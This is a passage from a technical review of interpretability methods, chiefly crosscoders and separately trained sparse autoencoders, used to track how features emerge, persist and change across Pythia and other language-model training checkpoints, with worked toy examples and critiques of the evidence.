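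A drawback of giving each feature only one activation per token is that the activation cannot show which model made the feature fire, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. Suppose that at step 1,000 the model recognises "cats" as plural but not "octopi", and that by step 2,000 it recognises both. On "octopi", the step-2,000 encoder may contribute 1.8 to the plural feature and the step-1,000 encoder 0.2. Both decoders then use the sum, 2.0, as the feature's activation.

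Reading one checkpoint through its own encoder, with the other's input left blank, doesn't reliably solve this. Yu and colleagues compared a small model before and after distillation, a kind of training in which a teacher model scores every token the student writes. The student's activations changed by only 7–12% of their length. When the inputs are this similar, training determines the sum of the two encoders but leaves their difference close to its random starting value. Yu and colleagues fix this by putting the same activation into both of the student's slots, so the undetermined difference cancels, and then repeating this with the other version of the student. Neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining may be similar enough to need the same treatment.

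### Why the penalty adds up the norms

The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the sum of its decoder norms. An alternative is to multiply by the length of its decoder vectors joined into one, $\sqrt{\sum_c \|W_{\text{dec},i}^c\|_2^2}$. The choice determines whether the crosscoder finds exclusive features at all. The table shows the penalty for several arrangements for two checkpoints when every active feature has an activation of 1.

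| Decoder norms at the two checkpoints | Cost under the sum | Cost under the joint length |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| One feature, (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

If a feature has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint, giving it the same norm at a second adds only 0.41 to the joint length, which favours sharing. A leftover norm of 0.1 at a checkpoint that barely needs the feature adds only 0.005, so there is very little pressure to remove it. The increase from each added checkpoint shrinks as the number of checkpoints grows. Extending a feature from 31 checkpoints to 32, with a norm of 1 at each, adds 0.09 to the joint length but 1 to the sum of the norms. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint version does not produce exclusive features.

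Lindsey and colleagues found that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and they suggest it for work in which exclusive features don't matter. But exclusive features are important for comparing checkpoints, because they are the clearest sign that something appeared or vanished.

Under the sum, one shared feature incurs the same penalty as two exclusive ones, as the last two rows show. The incentive to share features comes instead from the limited size of the dictionary, because a shared feature takes up one entry rather than two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this equal penalty can make concepts present in both models look exclusive to one.

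### Reading a change from norms and directions

The relative decoder norm compares a feature's strength at an earlier checkpoint, $c_1$, and a later one, $c_2$:

$$r_i = \frac{\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}\|_2}{\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_1}\|_2 + \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}\|_2}.$$

It is near 0 for a feature exclusive to the earlier checkpoint, near 1 for one exclusive to the later checkpoint, and 0.5 when the two norms are equal. The cutoffs are conventions. The open-source replication counts features between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive below 0.05 or above 0.95. With more than two checkpoints, the equivalent measure is each checkpoint's share of the total norm, which is $1/M$ when $M$ checkpoints use the feature equally.

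The decoder cosine compares directions:

$$\cos_i = \frac{W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_1}\cdot W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}}{\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_1}\|_2\;\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}\|_2}.$$

Take an invented feature that fires on plural subjects, in a model whose activations have only two numbers.

| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Step 2,000 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 |
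| Step 143,000 | (2.0, 0) | 2.0 |

Between steps 512 and 2,000, the feature's relative decoder norm is 2.0/2.1, or 0.95, which means the feature is almost absent at step 512 and strong at step 2,000.

The feature has not vanished, because its decoder norm at step 143,000 is still 2.0. If the norm had fallen back to 0.1, the relative decoder norm between the last two checkpoints would be 0.05, and the feature would count as lost.

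Between steps 2,000 and 143,000, the relative decoder norm is 0.5, so the feature stayed. The decoder cosine is 2.4/4, or 0.6, so the feature's direction turned by about 53 degrees. The cosine is informative only where both norms are substantial. Between steps 512 and 143,000 it is 1, but the step-512 vector is too short for this to be evidence of stability.

These two measures can distinguish cases that the label-free scores could not. In the earlier toy example, mean cosine and CKA were both 0.71 whether the later checkpoint had lost tense or grammatical number. Suppose a crosscoder learned one feature for each property from activations left at their original lengths. If the model lost tense, the relative decoder norm would be 0 for the tense feature and 0.5 for the grammatical-number feature. If it lost grammatical number, these values would be swapped. If all the activations only rotated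 by 45 degrees, both features would stay at 0.5, with decoder cosines of 0.71.

A change in how the model uses a feature is harder to detect than a change in the feature's direction. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that a low decoder cosine meant a new use of an old concept, but a rotation of the whole activation space would lower every feature's cosine without changing what any feature did. Checking whether one feature rotated or all of them did helps distinguish these cases. Later layers can also start using a concept while the layer under study represents it as before, and then neither the decoder norm nor the cosine changes.

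### How far to trust a decoder norm

A feature's decoder norms can be compared between checkpoints, but not with another feature's norms. Halving a feature's activations and doubling all its decoder vectors leaves both the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged, so a feature with a norm of 2.0 is not necessarily stronger than one with a norm of 1.0. *Learning to Read Out* notes that, for a crosscoder fitted to readout weights, only the shape of a feature's norm curve is meaningful, not its height. Researchers usually divide each curve by its highest value before plotting it. This rescaling doesn't change the relative decoder norm, which is a ratio.

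The initial rescaling of activations also makes each decoder norm depend on everything else in the activation. In the toy example, losing tense shortens the later activations from 1.41 to 1. Rescaling stretches them back to 1.41, which raises the relative decoder norm of the number feature from 0.5 to 0.59, even though the model's handling of number hasn't changed.

Ge and colleagues found a real case of this in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. At the start of its training, the part of the activation that encodes a token's position is larger than the part that encodes the token itself. After rescaling, the features present from initialization looked weak at first and peaked later, unlike in Pythia. So a gradual rise or fall shared by many features may come from another part of the activation growing or shrinking.

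Ge and colleagues also tested whether a feature's decoder norm tracks how strongly a checkpoint represents the feature. Using a crosscoder with 6,144 features on Pythia-160M, they trained a linear probe for each feature and checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was firing. If the norm does track strength, the probe should make fewer errors at checkpoints where the norm is larger. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

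That is good evidence that the norm reflects how easily a feature can be read from a checkpoint, at least for most features. But the labels came from the crosscoder's own activations, so the test couldn't show whether a feature corresponds to a concept the model itself uses.

### A version for many checkpoints

The plain crosscoder needs some changes to work well across dozens of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues replaced both the ReLU and the sparsity penalty.

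They object that ReLU with the usual penalty leaves many weak activations that are mostly noise. A common fix for autoencoders is JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024). It leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero. In a crosscoder, however, applying this threshold to the shared activation would switch a feature on at every checkpoint or at none.

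Ge and colleagues therefore put the decoder norm inside the threshold test. Let $z_i$ be the summed encoder output for feature $i$ before any threshold. The activation at checkpoint $c$ is

$$f_i^{c} = z_i \; H\big(z_i\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\|_2 - t_i\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the feature's threshold and $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The quantity compared with the threshold is the length of what the feature would add to the reconstruction at that checkpoint.

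The invented plural feature from earlier has norms of 0.1, 2.0 and 2.0. With a threshold of 0.1, a token where $z_i$ is 0.5 gives contributions of 0.05, 1.0 and 1.0, so the feature is off at step 512 and on at the two later checkpoints. A token where $z_i$ is 3 gives 0.3, 6.0 and 6.0, so the feature is on at all three. A feature that is weak at some checkpoint can therefore still fire there on the clearest examples, which keeps it from becoming permanently inactive.

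As a side effect, features absent from a checkpoint keep a small positive decoder norm there, probably because a closed gate removes the decoder vector from both the reconstruction and the penalty, so training stops shrinking it. In practice, "absent" has to mean a norm below some cut-off, not exactly zero.

The usual penalty has another defect, called shrinkage. It grows in proportion to a feature's contribution, so it shrinks even features that are clearly and correctly active. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, whatever their strength. Ge and colleagues approximate that count with the tanh function, which rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. A contribution of 1 gets a penalty of 0.76, and a contribution of 3 gets 0.995. Doubling the contribution from 3 to 6 adds only another 0.005, whereas it would double the usual penalty.

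Researchers at Anthropic had tried the tanh penalty on ordinary autoencoders and abandoned it. According to the February instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the penalty improved the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but made the features much harder to interpret. The researchers traced the problem to features that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and couldn't get rid of them by adjusting the penalty's settings.

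A later note by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explains why limiting the number of active features doesn't prevent this. Ten features that each fire on 1% of tokens add as much to the average count as one feature that fires on 10%, so the penalty is the same. Very frequent features will therefore form whenever they help reconstruction. To fix this, they add a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency.

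Ge and colleagues combined the two ideas. For a batch $B$ of tokens, they estimate how often feature $i$ fires at checkpoint $c$ as

$$\omega_i^{c} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\tanh\big(f_i(x)\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\|_2\big),$$

and the penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_i \omega_i^{c}\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i^{c}}{\omega_0}\right).$$

The constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra penalty becomes important. If it is 0.1, a feature with an estimated frequency of 10% adds 0.2 to the penalty, while ten features at 1% add 0.11 in total. Smith and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind removed most of the very frequent features from an ordinary autoencoder, with slightly worse reconstruction at the same sparsity. The penalty is still a sum of separate terms for each checkpoint, so it keeps the property that makes exclusive features possible.

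Initialization also affects how features line up across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues start crosscoder training with the same encoder and decoder matrices for every checkpoint, so every feature begins as a shared one, with a decoder cosine of 1, and any differences between checkpoints have to be learned. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed each Pythia checkpoint's activations about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone, so using the same feature numbering for all checkpoints seems to reduce accuracy very little.

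The same architecture also works on weights. *Learning to Read Out* fits a crosscoder to the rows of the readout matrix at 32 checkpoints. Each feature is a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, and its decoder norm shows when that direction was strong. This method requires no text and covers every token in the vocabulary, but it describes only the readout. Across three Pythia sizes and OLMo-2-7B, the dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in the rows.

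### The first comparison of two models

The first published use of a crosscoder for model diffing compared a fine-tuned model with its base model, rather than pretraining checkpoints. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They presented the work as a preliminary note, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

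The features fell into three clear clusters by relative decoder norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary. Some were easy to understand. For instance, certain base-model features represented kinds of conversation between a human and an assistant that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers chose these examples by hand, and most of the exclusive features were not easy to interpret.

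The open-source replication used a crosscoder with 16,384 features and found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found similar numbers on each side. The reason for the difference is unclear. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues again saw near-equal numbers in other Claude models, but their simulations didn't reproduce the symmetry. They suspect the cause is something particular to Anthropic's models or training set-up.

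Their simulations suggest why exclusive features are so hard to interpret. In the real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two models but also reduces the error in both, so when dictionary space is limited, it offers about twice the net benefit of an exclusive feature. An exclusive feature can match that benefit only by covering more contexts. In simulated data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, the exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, the difference disappeared.

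Real models have far more concepts than any dictionary so far has entries, so a bigger dictionary is only a partial answer. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features, forced each to have identical decoder vectors in both models, and applied only 10–20% of the normal sparsity penalty to them. These features captured much of what the models had in common. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one, most of the features still exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, usually connected with tool use or chatbot behaviour.

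A simpler way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to train an autoencoder on the base model and apply it to both. Such autoencoders often transfer well to the fine-tuned model, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a crosscoder becomes the better choice as fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. Two pretraining checkpoints can be much further apart in training than a base model and its fine-tuned version. For example, more than 99% of Pythia's training takes place between steps 1,000 and 143,000.

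## What one dictionary shows across a whole training run

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare two models. In a paper presented at ICLR 2026, Ge and colleagues used one to compare 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model at once, from its random starting weights to the end of training. As far as they know, they were the first to apply crosscoders to training checkpoints.

They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, mainly at the middle layer of each. For the smaller model they trained dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features, or 8 to 128 times the number of dimensions in its activations. Larger dictionaries gave a better trade-off between explained variance and sparsity. The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768 features, only 8 times the number of dimensions, so it probably gives a coarser picture of that model.

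### How far apart the checkpoints are

A crosscoder needs memory and compute in proportion to the number of checkpoints it covers. Ge and colleagues therefore used all 20 of Pythia's public checkpoints before step 10,000, but only 12 of the 134 after that. The table gives the gaps between the selected checkpoints in tokens, calculated from the batch size that Biderman and colleagues used for every Pythia model.

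| Part of training | Checkpoints used | Checkpoints available | Steps between neighbours | Tokens between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–512 | 11 | 11 | 1 to 256 | 2 million to 540 million |
| Steps 1,000–9,000 | 9 | 9 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Steps 14,000–34,000 | 4 | 21 | about 6,700 | 14 billion |
| Steps 47,000–143,000 | 8 | 97 | about 13,700 | 29 billion |

The crosscoder compares truly consecutive checkpoints only in the first 6% of training. A single gap between checkpoints near the end covers more training than the first 9,000 steps.

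Models can still change in important ways during the later part of training. Biderman and colleagues found that, in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on some tasks began after step 65,000 to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. A crosscoder trained on this selection of checkpoints could date such a change only to within about 13,700 steps.

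### Features present from the start and features that emerge

Ge and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features over training, with each curve scaled to a maximum of 1. Most curves followed one of two patterns.

Initialization features exist at step 0. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then gradually decline. These features typically fire on one particular token, such as "jump". An untrained network can have them because each token starts with its own random vector, and the random layers pass much of that vector on. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were initialization features. The drop at step 128 affects many features at once, so it may happen because another part of the activation grows temporarily and the rescaling shrinks everything else.

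Most emergent features start to form around step 1,000 and peak at many different points after that. One example is a feature that fires on singular verbs. A few emergent features appear only late in training.

If a smooth loss curve hides many sudden improvements, as Kangaslahti and colleagues suppose, features might be the units that appear suddenly. The features' curves only partly support this idea, because some rose abruptly and others gradually. Late in training, even a rise that looks abrupt could have taken up to 29 billion tokens.

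Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues measure a feature's lifetime by counting the checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. The share of checkpoints differs from the share of training time because the checkpoints are concentrated early in training. A feature that passes the threshold at step 14,000 and stays above it lasts for 38% of the checkpoints but 90% of training. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first passes the threshold at step 1,000 can last for at most 66% of the checkpoints. For such a feature, a lifetime above 60% is close to the maximum, so the evidence for persistence is stronger than the percentage suggests.

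The team also compared the directions of emergent features across checkpoints. They projected each feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint onto its vector at another, then averaged over features. Directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those after it. The directions then turned slowly, and at the end of training they were still noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be nearly orthogonal, so this similarity is good evidence that the crosscoder was tracking the same concepts.

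The evidence is weak for the universal turning point in direction that Ge and colleagues describe at step 1,000. Emergent features barely exist before that step, so their early decoder vectors are short and need not point in the later direction. The early and later vectors would be nearly orthogonal even if the model just hadn't represented those concepts earlier. Initialization features would be a better test because they have substantial norms both before and after step 1,000.

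### Simple features before complex ones

To see whether features emerge in a sensible order, Ge and colleagues wrote rules to pick out three well-known types of feature in the Pythia-6.9B dictionary. The rules use the 20 passages on which each feature is most active.

A previous-token feature fires on whatever comes after a certain token. Features counted as this type if more than 80% of their firings followed the same token and fewer than 30% were on the same token, and 230 met both conditions. There were also 827 induction features, which fire when a token recurs in a repeated sequence. The remaining type is context-sensitive features, which fire many times within certain kinds of text but rarely elsewhere. There were 822 of these.

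Previous-token features arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while the other two types mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because the usual induction circuit relies on an earlier component that records which token came before. The dates are harder to explain. *Learning to Read Out* reports that Olsson and colleagues found induction heads form about 1–2% of the way through training in large models. In Pythia, that would be between about steps 1,400 and 2,900, well before most of the induction features arose. These features may therefore reflect later refinements of an ability the model already had, and temporal splitting may have made some of the dates late.

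The three types make up less than 6% of the dictionary. For a broader test, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features. Claude read the ten passages on which each feature was most active and scored the feature from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). Features with higher scores tended to peak later in training, with a correlation of 0.309 (p = 0.002).

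A correlation of that size means complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak times. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. So complex features seem to peak later on average, but complexity is a weak predictor of when a particular feature will peak.

### Checking the dictionary against separate autoencoders

Ge and colleagues tested whether a dictionary shared by 32 checkpoints describes each of them poorly. For comparison, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder matched the autoencoders closely at every checkpoint in explained variance and number of active features, even though each autoencoder had only one checkpoint to describe. At the final checkpoint, the crosscoder had a slightly better trade-off between these two measures.

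The crosscoder has an advantage of its own in this comparison. Its encoder receives a token's activations at all 32 checkpoints, so it can use the other 31 to reconstruct the final one, while an ordinary autoencoder receives only the activation it has to reconstruct. Good reconstruction is also not enough to show that a feature represents the same concept throughout training.

### What the decoder-norm check establishes

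The conclusions about when features appear and how long they last depend on whether the decoder norm fairly measures a feature's strength. The main evidence that it does is the probe test described earlier, in which probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867. Ge and colleagues trained each probe on 100 million tokens, far more than enough to fit 768 weights, so the differences in error are unlikely to come from a lack of data.

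The test is not independent of the crosscoder, which supplies the labels. Each label records whether a feature fires, which the crosscoder computes by summing contributions from every checkpoint's activation. Suppose a feature has large encoder and decoder weights at step 143,000 and small ones at step 64. The activation at step 143,000 then largely determines the label, so a linear probe can predict the label from it fairly easily. The activation at step 64 contributes little, so a probe on it will probably do worse. This could produce a strong correlation even for a feature that matched no concept in the model.

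The test is also limited because many features have low norms before step 1,000 and high norms afterwards. If probe error is high before step 1,000 and low afterwards, it will correlate strongly with the norm even if smaller changes in norm mean nothing. The test is therefore better evidence that the norm shows whether a feature is present than that a fall from 1.0 to 0.7 means the concept weakened.

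A better test would use labels from outside the crosscoder. For the plural-noun feature, researchers could have people mark the plural nouns in a text, then check whether a probe for those marks improves when the feature's decoder norm rises. In a different kind of test, Ge and colleagues found that removing a few dozen features could disrupt performance on simple tasks, so at least some of the features seem to capture something the model uses.

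### Repeating the analysis

Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis with dictionaries of 24,576 features on two versions of Pythia-160M trained from other random seeds and on a Stanford GPT-2 model. All three models again had initialization features and emergent features, and the emergent ones started to rise around step 1,000. The main exception was that GPT-2's initialization features peaked later because of the rescaling problem described earlier.

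They also trained a crosscoder for the original Pythia-160M on activations from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, instead of SlimPajama, and the curves were nearly identical. This tests whether the result depends on the text used to build the dictionary, but not on the text used to train the model. When the team dropped every other checkpoint and fitted a crosscoder to the remaining 16, the overall pattern was the same, with less detail about timing.

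These repeats make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one random seed or one text collection. They compare the overall shape of the curves, though, so they don't show that a particular concept emerges at the same time in each model.

The proportion of features that follow each pattern may be less stable. *Learning to Read Out* used crosscoders for the readout weights, and 24% of the features in its main Pythia-1B dictionary peaked early and then declined. Refitting the dictionary using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards reduced that share to 0.02%. The proportions also varied between models. Nearly all features in the Pythia-6.9B readout persisted, whereas most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. Ge and colleagues included eight checkpoints from the first 64 steps, so the number of initialization features they found may depend on that choice.

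Separate dictionaries also show many changes early in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched their features afterwards. Most of the changes it tracked fell within the first 10,000 steps. This supports the general timing, but only three of the checkpoints, at steps 0, 1,000 and 10,000, cover that period, so they can't confirm that step 1,000 is a turning point.

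### From token statistics to features

Pythia's loss falls rapidly early in training, before most emergent features have begun to form. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how often tokens occur and which ones tend to follow which. Once it has nearly finished, it needs sparse features to reduce the loss further. They call these two periods the statistical learning phase and the feature learning phase.

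To test this, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies in a sample of 10 million tokens. If $P$ is the model's distribution over tokens and $Q$ is the distribution in the text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The unigram version compares how often each token occurs overall, and the bigram version compares how often each token follows a given token. Both quickly fell to low values in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

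Low divergences alone would not show that the model has learned only these statistics, because a model that has learned much more should also get them roughly right. The loss is more informative. Imagine a language with two tokens, in which "the" makes up 70% of the text and "cat" 30%. A model that gives each token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. Predicting the correct frequencies lowers the loss to 0.61, and the model can go lower only by using context. Any text has a similar lower limit for a model that uses only unigram frequencies, and another for a model that also uses bigram frequencies. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia's early loss approached these limits at about the time the divergences levelled off.

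This fits Chang and Bergen's earlier finding, cited in *Learning to Read Out*, that language models first predict from unigram frequencies and then roughly from bigram probabilities.

The other evidence concerns how fully the features use the space of activations. Ge and colleagues borrow a measure from Elhage and colleagues that assigns each feature a share of a dimension. For feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, this share is

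$$D_i^{c} = \frac{\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\|_2^2}{\sum_j \big(\hat{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\cdot W_{\text{dec},j}^{c}\big)^2} ,$$

where $\hat{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{c}$ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1. The more other features overlap with it, the smaller its share.

The five arrows spaced evenly around a circle each have a share of 0.4, and the shares add up to 2, the full number of dimensions. If all five pointed the same way, each share would be 0.2 and the total would be 1. A falling total means that the features are crowding into fewer directions.

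In both Pythia models, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. With the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the initialization features squeezed together to make room for the emergent ones. The total for Pythia-6.9B stayed lower, probably because its dictionary was small for a model of that size.

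The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the measure compares the decoder norms of different features, and their relative sizes are partly arbitrary. For example, two equally long decoder vectors 45 degrees apart have a total of 1.33. Doubling the length of one and halving that feature's activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the total to 1.22. Such a rescaling would affect a feature at every checkpoint, so the fall and later rise are more meaningful than the total at any one checkpoint.

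### How sharp the division is

The loss results support the idea that Pythia's early predictions rely mostly on simple token statistics, but they are weaker evidence about what the model represents internally at that stage. By step 512, the agreement probes in *Learning to Read Out* could read the subject's number from Pythia-6.9B almost perfectly after prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". The word "cabinet" doesn't reveal whether the subject was "key" or "keys", so bigram statistics cannot explain the probes' accuracy. Some information about longer contexts was therefore already present in the model before the proposed feature learning phase.

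The exact timing of the turning point is also uncertain. A feature that is weak at step 512 and clearly present at step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, could have formed at any time during the billion tokens in between.

Other parts of the model also change rapidly around then. *Learning to Read Out* found that Pythia's readout reorganizes most between steps 512 and 1,600. It also tested whether probes could identify 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from each token's readout weights in Pythia-160M. The category labels came from WordNet, a lexical database, rather than from a dictionary of learned features. For 33 of the categories, probe accuracy rose most between steps 128 and 1,000. This is compatible with a statistical phase, because words of the same category often follow similar words, so a model could learn some of the grouping from bigrams.

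The timing might also depend on Pythia's warmup, the first 1,430 training steps, during which the learning rate rises to its maximum. The warmup ends within the readout's window of change. In a model with 31 million parameters, halving the warmup did not change when readout features typically peaked. This is some evidence against the warmup as an explanation, but it comes from a single run of a much smaller model and concerns only the readout.

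In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, about 1–3% into its main pretraining stage, although this peak was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). If other models have such a turning point, it may come at a similar fraction of training rather than a similar step number.

Even the number of phases depends on the measure. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) measured how many directions the activations effectively spread over, and how unevenly, in Pythia and OLMo models of several sizes, and found a consistent sequence of three phases during pretraining.

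## The case for separate dictionaries matched afterwards

In a crosscoder, all the checkpoints share each feature's activation, so the plural feature in the earlier example fired on "octopi" even for checkpoints that did not yet represent the word as plural. A separate autoencoder for step 1,000 receives only that checkpoint's activations, so its plural feature can stay inactive on "octopi" while the matching feature at step 2,000 fires.

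Separate dictionaries are also easier to extend. A crosscoder for 32 checkpoints has no encoder or decoder for a thirty-third, so adding one generally means training the whole dictionary further. With separate dictionaries, researchers can train an autoencoder for each new checkpoint without changing the old ones, even while the model is still training. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, at least for readout weights, because the Pythia-160M dictionary in *Learning to Read Out* reconstructed checkpoints left out of its training nearly as well as those it was trained on.

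The best argument for matching separate dictionaries afterwards is that researchers can check each link between checkpoints, whereas a crosscoder's architecture fixes the links in advance. If they look for a feature's counterpart at the next checkpoint and the similarity score is low, they can conclude that there is no counterpart.

### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, an early method of this kind that keeps feature numbering consistent without a matching step. It trains the first autoencoder from random weights and starts each later one from the weights of the one before. Each later autoencoder then needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and its feature 4,012, for example, develops out of the previous autoencoder's feature 4,012.

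The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Suppose the gradient has norm at most $G$, and changing the weights by some distance changes a layer's activation by at most $L$ times that distance. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the activation by at most $\eta L G$. This bound is small if the learning rate is small, but most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound 1,000 times larger. The argument therefore makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that features keep their identity.

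Xu and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-410M and also checked other Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They distinguished token-level features, which fire on one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on related tokens such as "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level features existed in the untrained model, while concept-level features formed gradually. Ge and colleagues later found a similar division with a crosscoder.

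In a sample of 256 features, some kept the same token throughout, some began as noise and became organised, and some moved to a different token or a broader concept. The last group is hard to interpret because when a feature number changes meaning, the model might have changed, or the autoencoder might have reused an entry it no longer needed.

Xu and colleagues also measured how features form in a way that doesn't depend on the numbering. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the final checkpoint. They then went back to each earlier checkpoint and computed

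$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{the feature's 25 tokens}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random tokens}),$$

where $\overline{\text{sim}}$ is the average cosine between the activations of two tokens in the set. For most concept-level features, $M_i$ rose gradually. The curves almost had to end high, because the researchers chose the tokens at the final checkpoint, but nothing in the method forced the rise to be gradual. The features' directions kept turning after the features had formed and settled only late in training.

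### One-to-one matching

When each autoencoder starts from its own random weights, researchers have to match the features afterwards. They can score a possible match by the cosine between the two decoder vectors or by the correlation between the two features' activations on the same tokens. Correlation suits checkpoints better, because a feature can keep activating on the same tokens while its direction changes. It is also close to a crosscoder's definition of a shared feature.

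The table gives invented scores for three features at an earlier checkpoint and three at a later one.

| | Later feature P | Later feature Q | Later feature R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Earlier feature B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Earlier feature C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Matching the highest score first pairs A with P, then C with R, and leaves B with Q, for a total of 1.6. Pairing A with Q, B with P and C with R gives 2.0, the highest total possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this best assignment without trying all $n!$ possible assignments.

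If a researcher accepts only matches of at least 0.5, then under the best assignment A and B persist, C disappears and R appears. Under the first assignment, B would also seem to have disappeared and Q to have appeared.

The Hungarian algorithm may not give a feature its best match if a different assignment improves the total, and it can't represent one feature splitting into two. In practice, the choice of algorithm may not matter much. When Gerasimov and colleagues matched each feature to its nearest neighbour instead, the resulting set of matched features overlapped with the Hungarian set by about 98%.

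### About fifty features that last

*Features have life history. And we should care* applied Hungarian matching to four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. It scored matches by correlation across 20,000 tokens and accepted those of at least 0.5, a lenient threshold. If two features fire rarely, equally often and always at the same strength, their correlation is roughly the fraction of each one's firings that coincide with the other's, so two features could be matched even if only half of their firings coincide.

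New features appeared about 40 times faster per training step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of this difference could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first gap is 1,000 steps and the second is 9,000, so if each comparison produced the same number of false births, the rate per step would seem to fall ninefold. But the total number of births per gap also fell. Weighted by the number of tokens each new feature fires on, births in the second gap were about an eighth of those in the first for Pythia-160M and a fifth for Pythia-410M. The slowdown is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

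The researchers called a feature persistent if it remained matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features, of which 37 were already present at step 1,000. Pythia-410M had 49, of which 29 were already present at that step.

To test whether the model depended on the persistent features, the researchers removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured the rise in loss. They did the same with two other groups of similar size. The first group was non-persistent "roots", which had matched in fewer than four checkpoints. Roots are broad features whose tokens include most of the tokens of many narrower features. The second group was "leaves", which have no narrower features under them, and the researchers chose leaves that fired about as often as the persistent features. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

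| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
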